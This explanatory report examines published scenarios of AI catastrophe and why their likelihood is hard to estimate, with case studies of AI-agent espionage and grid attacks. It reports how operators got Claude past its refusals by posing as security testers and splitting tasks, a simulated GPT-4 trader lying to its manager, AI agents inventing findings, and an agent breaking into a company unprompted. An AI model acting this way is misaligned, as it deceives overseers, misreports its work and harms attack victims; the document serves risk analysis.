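# Published scenarios of AI catastrophe, and why their likelihood and consequences are hard to predict

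## What a risk scenario is and what it leaves unsaid

Scenarios of AI catastrophe are published accounts of how artificial intelligence could cause harm on a very large scale. Academic researchers, think tanks, governments and AI companies have produced them. Some take up a single paragraph, while others are long stories with dates and characters. The dangers range from espionage and attacks on power grids to pandemics, nuclear war and the loss of human control over AI systems.

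Authors differ on how large a harm must be to count as a catastrophe. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) uses the word for harms such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global social and political order. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) applies it to harms that reach roughly a tenth of the world's population. *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (Turchin and Denkenberger) reserves it for human extinction or the end of civilisation. A probability of "AI catastrophe" therefore means little unless the reader knows which definition was used. Existential risk is a narrower term, for catastrophes from which humanity could never recover. Extinction is the obvious example, but *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) also counts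 a permanent dystopia.

### Scenario, forecast and threat model

A scenario describes a possible chain of events. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) lists what a well-made scenario contains: a hazard (the source of the danger), the conditions that must hold beforehand, the events in causal order, the points where safeguards might work or fail, and the harm at the end. The list doesn't include a probability, so someone can write a good scenario while believing it will never happen.

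A forecast is a claim about how likely a defined event is by a stated date, such as "There is a 10 per cent chance that a cyberattack cuts off power to a million people for a week before 2030." In 2030 anyone can check whether the event took place, but one outcome won't prove the 10 per cent right or wrong. That takes a long run of forecasts. The forecast also includes no account of how the attackers would cut off the power.

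A threat model describes who or what could cause a harm, by which steps and under which conditions. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) treats a risk scenario as one particular manifestation of a threat model. In its example, the threat model is that AI could help cybersecurity experts build weapons that only states could build before. In the scenario, one such expert builds malware as good as Stuxnet, the worm that wrecked centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, and attacks a nuclear reactor out of personal resentment. The scenario adds a target and a motive to the threat model, which also covers scenarios with other targets and motives.

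The term "threat modeling" has no settled meaning. Touzet and colleagues reserve it for cases with an adversary who means harm, and Chin avoids it because some AI risks have no clear threat actor. The wider sense, in which an accident or an AI system can also be the threat, is more convenient for this literature because many of its scenarios have no villain.

### How catalogues sort their scenarios

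Much of this literature consists of catalogues, each organized differently. An early and influential one came out of a 2017 workshop at Oxford for specialists in AI safety, drones, cybersecurity and counterterrorism. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) sorts attacks by what they threaten. Digital attacks target computer systems. Physical attacks target people and infrastructure, for instance with drones. Political attacks, such as mass surveillance and fabricated videos of state leaders, damage a society's ability to argue truthfully and govern itself. Brundage, Avin and colleagues note that these categories overlap, since hacking a machine that then injures someone is both a digital and a physical attack.

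One of their invented stories is written as an interim police report. A cleaning robot of the same make as those in a German ministry enters the ministry's underground car park at night, follows two of the building's own robots into the service lift and parks beside them. On the day of the attack, it sweeps corridors like the others until it recognises the finance minister. Then it drives up to her, and a hidden bomb kills her. Investigators trace the robot to a shop in Potsdam, where somebody bought it with cash, and have no further leads.

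The story shows clearly how a commercial product could give a killer distance and anonymity. It leaves out how many such plots would fail for each one that worked, and how much the robot's AI added to what an assassin could already do with a parcel bomb. Brundage and colleagues acknowledged that their scenarios were not "definitive forecasts", that some might not be technically possible within five years, and that others might never happen even if they were possible.

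One reported survey result resembles a forecast. In a survey of people attending Black Hat, a computer security conference, 62 per cent of respondents believed that attackers would use AI within twelve months. That figure is the share of respondents who held the belief, not the probability that it was true, and we don't know how confident each of them was. The prediction was also hard to check, because investigators often cannot tell whether a successful attack was produced by AI, simple automation or human labour.

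The 2018 authors limited themselves to deliberate harm, with technology that existed or might plausibly exist within five years. They left out races between developers who cut corners on safety, and conflicts that spiral because autonomous weapons react too fast, though they called such threats "real, important, and urgent". Hendrycks and colleagues take these in by sorting according to the kind of cause:

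- Malicious use has an intentional cause. Somebody sets out to do harm, for example by making a biological weapon.
- An AI race has a structural cause: competition pushes companies and armies to deploy unsafe systems, or to hand decisions to them, even though nobody wants the result.
- Organisational risks are accidental. A laboratory with a poor safety culture might leak a dangerous system, or let thieves take it.
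- Rogue AIs have an internal cause, in the system's own goals. It might pursue a badly specified aim to extremes, seek power, or deceive the people who oversee it.

Chin's 2025 catalogue has six entries: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; sudden loss of control; gradual loss of control; environmental harm; and geopolitical conflict. He describes each along seven dimensions: whether anyone intends the harm, whether the AI system causes it by succeeding or failing at something, whether humans or AI systems act, whether there is one agent or several, whether the harm follows in a straight line or through feedback loops, whether it falls on those involved or on bystanders, and whether it is a direct or knock-on effect. A weapons attack is intentional, has a single agent and leads to harm in a straight line. Gradual loss of control is unintentional, involves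 several agents and causes harm through feedback loops. These distinctions are useful in practice because checks on customers may stop a terrorist but cannot prevent a harm that no one intends.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) covers only events that kill all or almost all humans, and a coarser scheme can suit this narrower purpose. It classifies these events by whether the killing was intended and, if so, whether by a state, another institution, an individual or the AI itself.

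### Why a catalogue need not rank its entries

None of these schemes puts the most likely scenario first. *Catastrophic AI Scenarios* (Eisenpress, 2024) is a page published by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale technological risks. Eisenpress warns that his examples are not a full list "or even the most likely risks", and says he chose them because the danger is "already visible". In one example, researchers made the language model GPT-4 a stock trader in a simulation. Under pressure to make a profit, it traded on an insider tip and then lied about this to its simulated manager. The experiment is good evidence that one step in a story about deceptive AI can occur, but weak evidence about how often it would occur outside a laboratory, and weaker still about whether a catastrophe would follow.

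Chin chose risks that the literature commonly discusses, three of them because leading AI companies already test for the relevant capabilities, and he assigns neither probabilities nor severity. Hendrycks and colleagues say that some of the catastrophes they describe are more likely than others and that some are mutually exclusive. Turchin and Denkenberger collect several dozen scenarios and leave relative probabilities to future work. They argue, reasonably, that one has to list the full range of hypotheses before weighing them. They also infer from the number of failure modes that more will be found. That may be true, but a list also gets longer when its compilers search harder, and listing ten variants of one idea does not make it ten times as likely.

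Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) think people can act on a scenario that has no number attached. They make this case in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models largely drafted and the authors checked. Defence planners argue about the probability of a contingency but do not wait for agreement before preparing for it. They look for cases that are plausible, serious and demanding. Touzet and colleagues are less comfortable with this, arguing that scenarios cannot support real trade-offs without estimates. The planners' practice seems sound for drawing up response options. But money and attention are limited, so someone has to decide which option to pay for, and judging a scenario "plausible" then serves as a rough estimate of its probability.

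Sarma and colleagues point out that a bare forecast of 20 per cent gives a decision-maker little information about whether any particular action would change that probability. They recommend asking conditional questions, such as how likely an event is if a government adopts a given policy, compared with how likely it is otherwise.

### Likelihood, consequence and ignorance

Kaplan and Garrick, two risk analysts, proposed in 1981 that a risk has three parts: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Touzet and colleagues adopt this definition for AI. A scenario supplies the first part. The other two are separate unknowns, so learning one does not settle the other. For example, a danger with a one-in-ten chance each year of killing a thousand people and a danger with a one-in-ten-thousand chance each year of killing a million both have an expected toll of 100 deaths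 a year. A few decades of records would give a fair check on the first probability, but centuries of records could not show whether the second was ten times too high.

Consequences can also vary widely within a single scenario. An attack on a power grid might leave a city without electricity for one evening or several weeks, depending on repairs, weather and luck. Most published attempts to estimate AI risk measure what a model can do rather than estimating these consequences. Touzet and colleagues object that such scores are only one input to a risk estimate, since harm also depends on who uses the model, against which target, and what happens next.

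Estimates of likelihood usually start from the base rate, which is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past. For AI catastrophes, it is hard to decide which kind of event to count. Chin's precedent for a biological attack is the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people in the United States and infected 17 others. Hendrycks and colleagues begin their account of malicious use with the cult Aum Shinrikyo, whose chemical attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 13. A forecaster who counts all attacks with chemical or biological agents has some history to use, but neither case belongs in a count of attacks that kill several million. Modern AI played no part in either, so even a well-chosen rate would need an adjustment that can't be derived from past events.

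This reflects a distinction between randomness and ignorance. A coin known to be fair has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads because the toss is random. Someone might also give a bent coin that nobody has tossed a 50 per cent chance, having no reason to favour either side, but that number expresses ignorance, or epistemic uncertainty. Further tosses can change the estimate for the bent coin but not for the fair one. After ten heads in a row, the fair coin still has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads, while someone who began by treating every possible bias of the bent coin as equally likely should now put its chance at 11/12, or about 92 per cent.

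Advanced AI is much more like the bent coin. Touzet and colleagues attribute the uncertainty to a lack of historical data, outsiders' lack of access to the models, and the way developers make them. Training fits billions of internal values to data, so there is no blueprint from which to predict behaviour. An average estimate of 10 per cent could mean that every expert says 10, or that half say 1 and half say 19. An analyst can show the difference by drawing a separate risk curve for each expert or source, with the spread between the curves indicating the uncertainty. Other methods replace a single probability with a lower and an upper figure, called belief and plausibility.

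### The probability of a chain of steps

One thing does follow from the form of a scenario alone. A story cannot be more probable than its least probable step, because the whole story happens only if every step does. For two steps, A and then B, the rule is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

In an invented example, criminals have a 30 per cent chance of obtaining an AI system able to run a major cyberattack within five years. If they do, there is a 20 per cent chance of a week-long national blackout in the same period. The probability of both is 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06, or 6 per cent, which is lower than either figure. If the author adds that the blackout brings down the government, and this has a 50 per cent chance if the earlier steps happen, the probability of the whole story falls to 3 per cent. Yet the longer story may well feel more convincing, because people tend to judge an event likely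 when they can easily picture it, and detail makes it easier to picture.

The words "given A" matter. Suppose the probability of such a blackout from any cause, with or without AI, is 10 per cent. Someone who treated the steps as independent and multiplied 0.30 by 0.10 would get 3 per cent for the two-step story, half the right answer. Steps in AI scenarios often depend on each other, since the same advance can make several of them easier at once, so multiplying their separate probabilities can make a scenario seem less likely than it is.

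Readers can also be too reassured if they forget that the rule applies to one story, while a catastrophe may have many routes to it. Five stories that each have a probability of 4 per cent, no two of which can happen together, give a 20 per cent chance that one of them comes true. (If they can happen together, the total is lower, because simple addition counts the overlap twice.) Engineers draw this as a fault tree, in which the steps of one route join at an "and" and alternative routes meet at an "or". A critic who multiplies the probabilities of ten steps and gets a tiny number has shown that one story is unlikely. An estimate of the overall danger would have to include the other branches too, and nobody has a complete tree for AI.

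### Eight cases

No one can analyze every possible scenario, and scenario analysis has no built-in rule for choosing among them. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), a review of techniques from safety-critical industries, says the choice of driving forces depends largely on the participants' knowledge and expertise. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends selecting a representative set of scenarios, considering the actors, any historical record, and what AI makes newly possible.

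The eight cases below cover misuse, conflict, loss of control and concentration of power, and each poses a different forecasting problem. Espionage with AI agents (systems that pursue a goal over many steps with software tools and little human input) leaves evidence, but spies hide most of it. The likelihood of cyberterrorism depends on whether anyone who wants to black out a country is ever able to do it. For a pandemic, it is hard to estimate uplift, or how much more someone can do with AI than with the other means available. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so forecasts about AI advice in a nuclear crisis have to use near misses in place of a base rate. For agents that break into outside systems on their own, the problem is whether small incidents predict large ones. *AI 2027* describes a takeover in many steps, each with a date. A slow loss of human influence might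 never include an event that shows whether a forecast was right. Coups have a long history, but plotters have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, and AI might remove that need.

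## Espionage carried out with AI agents

Spying through computer networks takes a lot of skilled labour. Somebody has to map the target's systems, find a weakness, try another route if the first one fails, and read the stolen files to find the useful ones. Even a large spy service has a limited number of people who can do this, so it has to choose its targets.

In this scenario, AI agents take over most of the work of espionage. An operator names a target and a goal. One agent breaks the goal into tasks and hands them to others, which look for weak points, collect passwords, move from machine to machine and sort the files they find. The operator occasionally approves the next stage. Because many agents can run at once, an intelligence service could attack hundreds of ministries and companies in the time it used to spend on a few, and groups without experienced hackers could run operations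 they couldn't before. The scenario requires only a capable model, software that connects it to hacking tools, and targets that haven't fixed old weaknesses.

The immediate harm is a loss of secrets, which falls far short of the several million deaths that Chin gives as an example of catastrophe. But espionage can lead to worse harm. An intruder who can copy a power company's files may also be able to shut down its equipment, and the stolen secrets may include weapon designs or AI systems. Espionage with AI agents is already happening, so forecasters might expect to predict it well.

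### Theft of the AI models themselves

The most valuable thing to steal from an AI company is a model's weights, the numerical values set in training. Whoever copies them can run the model on their own machines and remove its safeguards with some further training. The developer cannot take back the copy or shut it down.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a RAND report, sets out five security levels for AI developers. A developer reaches a level when it can probably stop the attackers named there:

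1. amateurs;
2. professional hackers looking for easy targets;
3. criminal syndicates, and insiders such as a disloyal employee;
4. standard operations by the world's most capable state hacking services;
5. the operations to which those services give top priority.

The levels rank attackers by their resources, including skilled people. If agents make skilled labour cheap, a criminal group could carry out an operation that once required a state's resources, and a company could drop a level even if its defences stayed the same.

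Spies are interested in the companies that hold such models. CrowdStrike (2026), a security firm, attributes more than 58 per cent of state-sponsored "targeted intrusions" against technology companies to groups linked to China, and says the goal is AI capabilities. The percentage doesn't measure how many of those intruders were after models, since technology companies also hold customer data and routes into their customers' networks. CrowdStrike also attributes 47 per cent of state-sponsored "interactive intrusions" in the sector to a North Korean group. The two shares add up to more than 100 per cent, so they must come from different counts.

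A developer can copy a model's abilities without breaking in, by training its own model on a large number of the other model's answers. This is called distillation. eWeek's *CrowdStrike Report Flags China-Linked Espionage Risk to AI IP* (2026) describes a White House memo of April 2026 that accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of trying to distill leading American systems on an industrial scale.

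### GTG-1002

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) was the first detailed account of a spying campaign run largely by AI agents. Anthropic detected the campaign, which used its own model, in mid-September and attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it labelled GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

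Anthropic trains its Claude models to refuse such work. The operators got round this by claiming to work for security firms that were testing defences, and by splitting the attack into small jobs that looked harmless on their own. In one sequence, the agents worked for one to four hours before a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. People also authorised the use of stolen passwords and made the final decision on which data to take.

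Judging from the speed, volume and pattern of the requests, Anthropic estimates that AI carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. We can't tell from this share of effort whether the operation would have worked without the people who chose the targets and approved each escalation. Some of the AI's work wasn't useful, because Claude often exaggerated its findings and occasionally invented them, for instance by reporting passwords that didn't work. The operators therefore had to check its results.

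Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report contained none of the technical traces, such as server addresses, that would help other defenders look for the same intruders. He also said the techniques were standard. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, suggested that the alarm served people who wanted to regulate open models out of existence.

The missing traces are a weakness because outsiders can't check the estimate of 80 to 90 per cent without them. The report also gives no grounds for blaming the Chinese state. Anthropic itself says the techniques were ordinary, but that matters less because the scenario depends on scale, not on new kinds of attack. LeCun's suspicion is a reason to want evidence from someone other than an AI developer. By the following year, the security company Deepwatch had provided some. It described intrusions into government systems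 in Thailand, Taiwan and Afghanistan by suspected Chinese state operators, who used a DeepSeek model for reasoning and Anthropic's Claude Code to carry out commands.

### ARTEX

GTG-1002 had built its own framework around Claude. Less than a year later, on 26 July 2026, a developer using the name Autumn-27 posted one called ARTEX on the code-sharing site GitHub, where anyone could download it. ARTEX was made for penetration testing, in which an organisation authorises an attack on its own systems to find weak points. According to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026), attackers were using it within weeks, and on 7 October CrowdStrike reported a break-in at a South Korean finance company. The developer denied any involvement and closed the project, but by then GitHub users had made more than 12,000 copies.

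The most widely publicised spying campaign began on 17 October. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* reports that a group CrowdStrike links to China and calls Vapor Panda attacked more than 200 organisations in 11 days, all through a single ARTEX controller. The group's targets included foreign ministries, American defence and semiconductor companies, and telecoms providers. CrowdStrike confirmed intruder activity at nine organisations, where the group had installed a hidden way to get back in. A human operator still gave instructions in Chinese at decision points.

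Microsoft attributed another October campaign to Storm-0940, a group it describes as aligned with the Chinese state. The group compromised a backup service run by ConnectWise, a supplier of IT management software, and then tried to sign in to the accounts of more than 2,250 customers.

On 13 November, the FBI issued an alert about ARTEX, an AI-driven penetration-testing framework. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) summarises it. Various attackers had used the tool since at least August, against targets from banks to healthcare. Some had gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. ARTEX has no AI model of its own, and most attackers connected it to DeepSeek models, which were cheap and had no visible guardrails when the user described the job as a penetration test. Soha's *FBI cảnh báo tin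 tặc lợi dụng công cụ AI ARTEX* (2026), a Vietnamese report, notes that the alert does not attribute the attacks to any government or give the number of organisations breached.

*Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that on 25 November Microsoft named four Chinese-linked groups and two North Korean ones that were using ARTEX, and found that the tool introduces no new attack techniques. The security company Kaspersky had already said of a campaign using a different framework that the commands reaching a victim's machine were familiar, and that what was new was the attack's speed and ease. An organisation that has fixed the known vulnerabilities should therefore be about as hard to break into as before, but if it has missed one, it has much less time to react.

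People may be doing less of the work. In early November, iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* quoted Google analyst Rohit Nambiar as seeing no evidence yet of hacking without a human in the loop. Later that month Google reported its first such case, described in Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits with no human* (2026). Google's researchers had found an exposed server whose agents turned newly published security fixes into working attacks and launched them. The operator had written notes in Russian and seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites, which doesn't look much like state espionage. The finding also covers only the discovery and use of software flaws, not a whole spying operation. Google also has evidence, more relevant to this scenario, that one group linked to China was building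 its own automated attack framework, probably for espionage.

### The breaches of government agencies

In late November, the New York Times reported that intruders had broken into a system used by the CIA and at least two other American intelligence agencies. Several other news organisations soon had sources for the same breach, so it's reasonable to treat it as real. The breach exposed unclassified information from a system for analysing open-source intelligence, which is material that is publicly available or for sale. According to WPXI's *Hackers breach CIA’s unclassified computer system* (2026), an official of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, one of the agencies affected, told CNN that there had been "no disruptions to critical capabilities or classified systems".

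The evidence linking the attack to AI is weaker, because it rests on unnamed officials who told the Times they believed the intruders had used ARTEX. The evidence linking it to China is weaker still. Israel National News' *Cyberattack breaches CIA and two other US intelligence agencies* states that investigators had not established who was responsible. According to TechRadar's *Hackers breach CIA system in possible ARTEX cyberattack and leak unclassified data*, two of the Times's sources pointed to early signs of Chinese involvement, one of which was the use of ARTEX itself. But thousands of copies existed by then, and North Korean groups and ordinary criminals were also using the tool, so its use is weak evidence of who was behind the attack.

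Reports of breaches at the Agriculture Department and in an FBI criminal information database appeared around the same time. Two of CNN's sources said the FBI incident did not appear to be related to the one at the intelligence agencies.

A case in Greece has firmer attribution. By early December, Michalis Bletsas, the head of the country's cybersecurity authority, had confirmed that a known Chinese hacking group was behind an attack on the foreign ministry. The headline of Proto Thema's *Οι Κινέζοι χάκερ Vapor Panda πίσω από την κυνβερνοεπίθεση στο ΥΠΕΞ* identifies the group as Vapor Panda. That identification relies on similarities with CrowdStrike's account of a break-in at an unnamed Greek government body.

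### Why the cases are hard to count

These cases are real, but forecasters can't yet get a usable base rate from them, partly because the numbers depend heavily on whether one counts attempts or successes.

| Campaign | Organisations attacked | Intrusions confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, 2025 | roughly 30 | "a handful" |
| Vapor Panda, October 2026 | more than 200 | 9 |
| ConnectWise customers, October 2026 | more than 2,250 | at least 162 |

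News outlets disagree on what the FBI said about the ConnectWise case. Anews' *FBI warns hackers using AI-powered tool to automate cyberattacks worldwide* (2026) quotes the bureau as describing "attempted authentication" against those customers' accounts, while Infosecurity Magazine reports that the attackers gained access to them. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026) gives the lower figure in the table, about one account in fourteen, which comes from the security company Huntress.

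CrowdStrike confirmed nine intrusions by Vapor Panda in its report, but told the news site CyberScoop that about 140 targets had been compromised, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026). The larger figure includes cases in which CrowdStrike has only moderate confidence. A base rate calculated from it would be about sixteen times as high as one calculated from the smaller figure.

Counting the attackers' equipment doesn't show how common this espionage is. Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* (2026) reports that the company Censys found 1,465 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet. About 650 sat in two blocks of identical machines, leaving roughly 815 that looked distinct. Some may belong to legitimate testers, and the count would miss careful spies, who wouldn't leave a control panel in public view.

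### Detection

Undetected campaigns are a bigger problem. Suppose that investigators detect ten campaigns in a year. If they catch half of all campaigns, about 20 took place. If they catch one in ten, about 100 did. The calculation is simple:

real campaigns ≈ detected campaigns ÷ share detected.

Nobody knows what share of espionage cases is detected. If ten cases have been detected, a share between 10 and 50 per cent would mean a real total between 20 and 100, and an eleventh detected case would hardly narrow that range.

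The share of campaigns that investigators detect also varies by the kind of campaign. Google says that the current frameworks trade stealth for speed and leave traces that make them easier to catch. If eight of the ten detected campaigns were noisy and two were quiet, and investigators caught 80 per cent of noisy campaigns but only 5 per cent of quiet ones, there would have been about 10 noisy campaigns and 40 quiet ones. Quiet campaigns would then be the majority, despite making up only a fifth of those detected.

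Each observer also misses some activity. Anthropic can see how people use Claude but not DeepSeek. CrowdStrike sees most where customers have installed its sensors, and in one case the Vapor Panda operator told the agents to look for Windows machines without those sensors. Some discoveries are partly luck. TheNote's *Claude Code and DeepSeek Powered Chinese Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2026) says that researchers at Hunt.io "stumbled onto" a campaign, apparently the one that Deepwatch described, while following up other infrastructure. Logs taken from the attackers' own servers can also be misleading. Check Point, another security company, found that ARTEX agents still report successes that never happened, as Claude had done for GTG-1002.

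A rising count of attacks may partly reflect better detection. CrowdStrike observed roughly 45 attacks by agents in September 2026 and 126 in October, before the month had ended. ARTEX was spreading, so some of the increase is surely real. But CrowdStrike had also just published its first ARTEX case, and analysts find more of what they have learned to recognise. If 100 campaigns took place in each of two months and the share detected rose from 10 to 30 per cent, the recorded number would triple.

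Comparing two companies' lists of detected campaigns can help estimate how many campaigns both missed. If one company finds ten campaigns, another finds eight, and four appear on both lists, the first company caught half of the second company's cases. That suggests it caught half of all campaigns, so about 20 took place. The method works only if the companies search independently and are equally likely to catch any campaign. In practice they share leads, which makes the lists overlap more and the estimate too low. They also use different names, which makes overlaps hard to spot. For example, Microsoft's Storm-0940 also goes by CovertNetwork-1658 and ORB07.

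### Attribution and incentives

Espionage is harder to count when spies use the same tools as other people. ARTEX users have included state groups, a South Korean gang whose seven suspected members were arrested, and a researcher whose agent broke into a company during a test without being told to. *China-Nexus JadeProx Uses New TriBack Loader in Government and Healthcare Attacks* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports a warning from the security firm Group-IB about another set of intrusions. Hacking tools circulate freely among groups linked to China, so finding the same tools in two attacks does not show that the same group carried out both. Spies may also route attacks through other people's equipment. *FBI Seizes Chinese Hacker Platforms That Targeted NASA And The Senate* (Leong, 2026) describes a Chinese contractor that sent its traffic through infected routers and cameras near its targets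 to make the traffic look local.

Most public evidence comes from companies that can gain from publishing it. Security firms sell protection, and a striking case attracts customers. An AI developer that reports misuse can show that its monitoring works and, as LeCun suspected, may help its case for regulation. Victims often prefer to say nothing, and governments keep much of what they know secret. These pressures don't make the published cases false, but they affect which cases reach the public, so it is unclear whether the public record exaggerates or understates the problem.

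### The missing comparison with human hackers

Even a complete list of attacks by agents wouldn't show how much AI had added, because we'd also need to know what the same groups would have done without it. People have run very large campaigns with older methods. SC Media's *US intelligence site breached* reports that Chinese groups exploiting flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software affected more than 400 organisations, and it doesn't mention AI agents. CrowdStrike says a password-guessing campaign by another group, Murky Panda, affected more than 340 American organisations. Vapor Panda's 200 targets and nine confirmed intrusions are not unusually large numbers by comparison.

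Agents may still have saved a great deal of labour. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told CyberScoop that a person at a keyboard typically issued up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500, but a thousand commands may yield nothing of value. In another release, CrowdStrike (2026) said that security alerts triggered by AI agents had grown 2.5 times as fast as those triggered by people. This compares only growth, so it doesn't show which kind is more common. A better measure of uplift would be the valuable information obtained per skilled person, with and without agents, but none of these figures provides it.

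CrowdStrike forecasts that groups linked to China will "highly likely" go on adopting such frameworks over the next twelve months. That is hard to disagree with, but it doesn't estimate how many organisations will lose secrets. A forecaster could ask something easier to check, such as whether a government will publicly blame a named group for using AI agents to breach a foreign ministry before 2028. That question would have a clear answer, but the answer would depend on detection and politics as well as on how much spying took place.

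### Damage that stays hidden

The consequences are even harder to estimate. A spy copies files and leaves the originals in place, so the owner may not notice the theft. The CIA lost a large collection of its own hacking tools in 2016 and found out only a year later, when WikiLeaks published information about them, according to Roskomsvoboda's *Разработавший хакерские инструменты Центр киберразведки ЦРУ допустил собственный взлом и утечки*, a Russian account of the agency's internal report. The agency then had to shut down some intelligence operations. If the thief had kept quiet, the CIA might not have found out until much later.

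The harm from a theft is hard to estimate even after the victim discovers it, because the victim would need to know what the thief understood, who else received the material, and which later decisions it changed. If a government does badly in trade talks two years after a breach at its foreign ministry, the other side may have read its negotiators' instructions, or may simply have negotiated better. The harm from stolen AI weights would be just as hard to estimate, since they might contribute a lot to a rival's next model or almost nothing.

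Agents can also make data stolen years ago more useful. In the Greek case that CrowdStrike described, the operator gave the agent a file exported from the victim's mail server in 2022. It contained digital keys that the organisation had probably never replaced, and the agent used them to read mailboxes in 2026. For the next step, the operator supplied another key, which he said came from an email leak in May 2024. Agents can also search stolen material far faster than people can, as Anthropic observed in the GTG-1002 campaign, so a spy service may now find useful information in archives that its analysts never had time to read.

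## Cyberterrorism against power, water and other essential services

An intruder in a power company's network may want to disrupt its operations as well as steal its files. Anyone who takes over the computers that run generators, pumps or cooling equipment can switch off or damage that equipment, which also harms people who have never dealt with the company.

Cyberterrorism, in the narrow sense, is an attack through computer networks by a non-state group. It causes serious physical or economic harm and is meant to frighten a population or coerce a government for a political end. State sabotage can use the same techniques and do the same damage, but a government is behind it and has to fear retaliation. Criminals attack for money rather than for a political end.

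Real cases are harder to classify. In 2024, the FBI warned American hospitals that hackers in Iran were trying to hold their systems to ransom. Combs (2025) reports in *Iranian cyber attack against US would be 'red line', FBI warns* that, according to Brett Leatherman, head of the bureau's cyber division, the hackers turned out to be freelancers after money. The security firm Trustwave has counted more than 60 hacking groups that support Iran, according to ABC News' *Iranian-backed hackers go to work after US strikes*. Some have ties to military or intelligence agencies, and others act entirely alone. After Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, hackers broke into an emergency alert app and used it to tell Israelis that a nuclear missile was coming. The attack was political and must have been terrifying, but it doesn't meet the narrow definition because it destroyed nothing.

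### Business Blackout

*Business Blackout* (2015), a report by the London insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge's Centre for Risk Studies, presents a scenario in which an unidentified group wants to disrupt the United States. The group hires a small team of programmers who know how electricity systems work, but doesn't tell them what they are working on. The programmers spend months studying the grid and then plant malware in the control rooms of power stations, where it lies dormant. A few companies notice odd traffic, take it for a fault, wipe the machines and tell nobody.

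The malware reaches more than 100 sites, but safety equipment protects 57 per cent of the control rooms. The attackers decide that 50 generators will be enough and strike in July, when demand is high. The generators overload and burn out. Other power stations disconnect to avoid damage, and the blackout spreads across 15 states and Washington DC, leaving 93 million people without electricity.

In the story, about half the area has power again within three days, but parts of New York City wait up to two weeks. Much of the delay occurs because companies don't want to reconnect their generators until they know what destroyed the others. Old people die in the heat, traffic lights fail, and some hospitals' backup generators break down. A chemical plant without power contaminates a local water supply, and 10,000 people need treatment. Investigators suspect hostile states but never prove who did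 it, so it remains unclear whether this was terrorism or sabotage.

The study has three variants:

| Variant | Generators damaged | Weeks until 90% of power is back | Loss to the US economy over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 50 | 2 | $243 billion |
| S2 | 50 | 3 | $544 billion |
| X1 | 100 | 4 | $1,024 billion |

The attackers damage the same number of generators in S1 and S2, but the loss in S2 is more than twice as large because the power stays off longer. Even someone who knew the attackers' whole plan in advance could therefore misjudge the loss by a factor of two.

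Lloyd's calls the scenario improbable and says it is not a prediction. It also places the scenario within the 1-in-200-year benchmark for losses that insurers must be able to survive, which means a 0.5 per cent chance in any given year. But no cyberattack had yet caused catastrophic losses across many companies at once, so Lloyd's had no earlier cases from which to calculate a frequency. A few months later, in December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to roughly 225,000 customers in western Ukraine for a few hours.

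### What AI might change

The plan in *Business Blackout* needs programmers who understand generator controls, a second team to watch for signs of discovery, and power engineers to estimate the effect. If AI can do part of this work, a smaller or less expert group could attempt the attack.

In August 2026, five American agencies jointly issued NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*. They warned that unidentified attackers were using AI-generated scripts against programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the small industrial computers that operate pumps, valves and motors. The agencies wrote that AI was "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required", but put no figure on the reduction. They judged that the attackers were studying targets and preparing for later disruption. The warning is good evidence that somebody uses AI in the early stages of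 such attacks, but it doesn't show that AI has helped anyone to finish one.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated networks, called cyber ranges, to test whether AI models can complete a multi-step cyberattack without human help. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes two of them: "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a corporate network, and "Cooling Tower", a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. AISI compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each time it multiplied the computing power a model could use during an attack by the same factor, the model's performance rose by a similar amount, with no sign of levelling off.

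In May 2026, an Anthropic model called Claude Mythos Preview became the first to complete both ranges, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. It succeeded in six of ten attempts on the corporate network and three of ten on the industrial system. With only ten attempts, a model with a true success rate anywhere between about 7 and 65 per cent could plausibly have succeeded three times.

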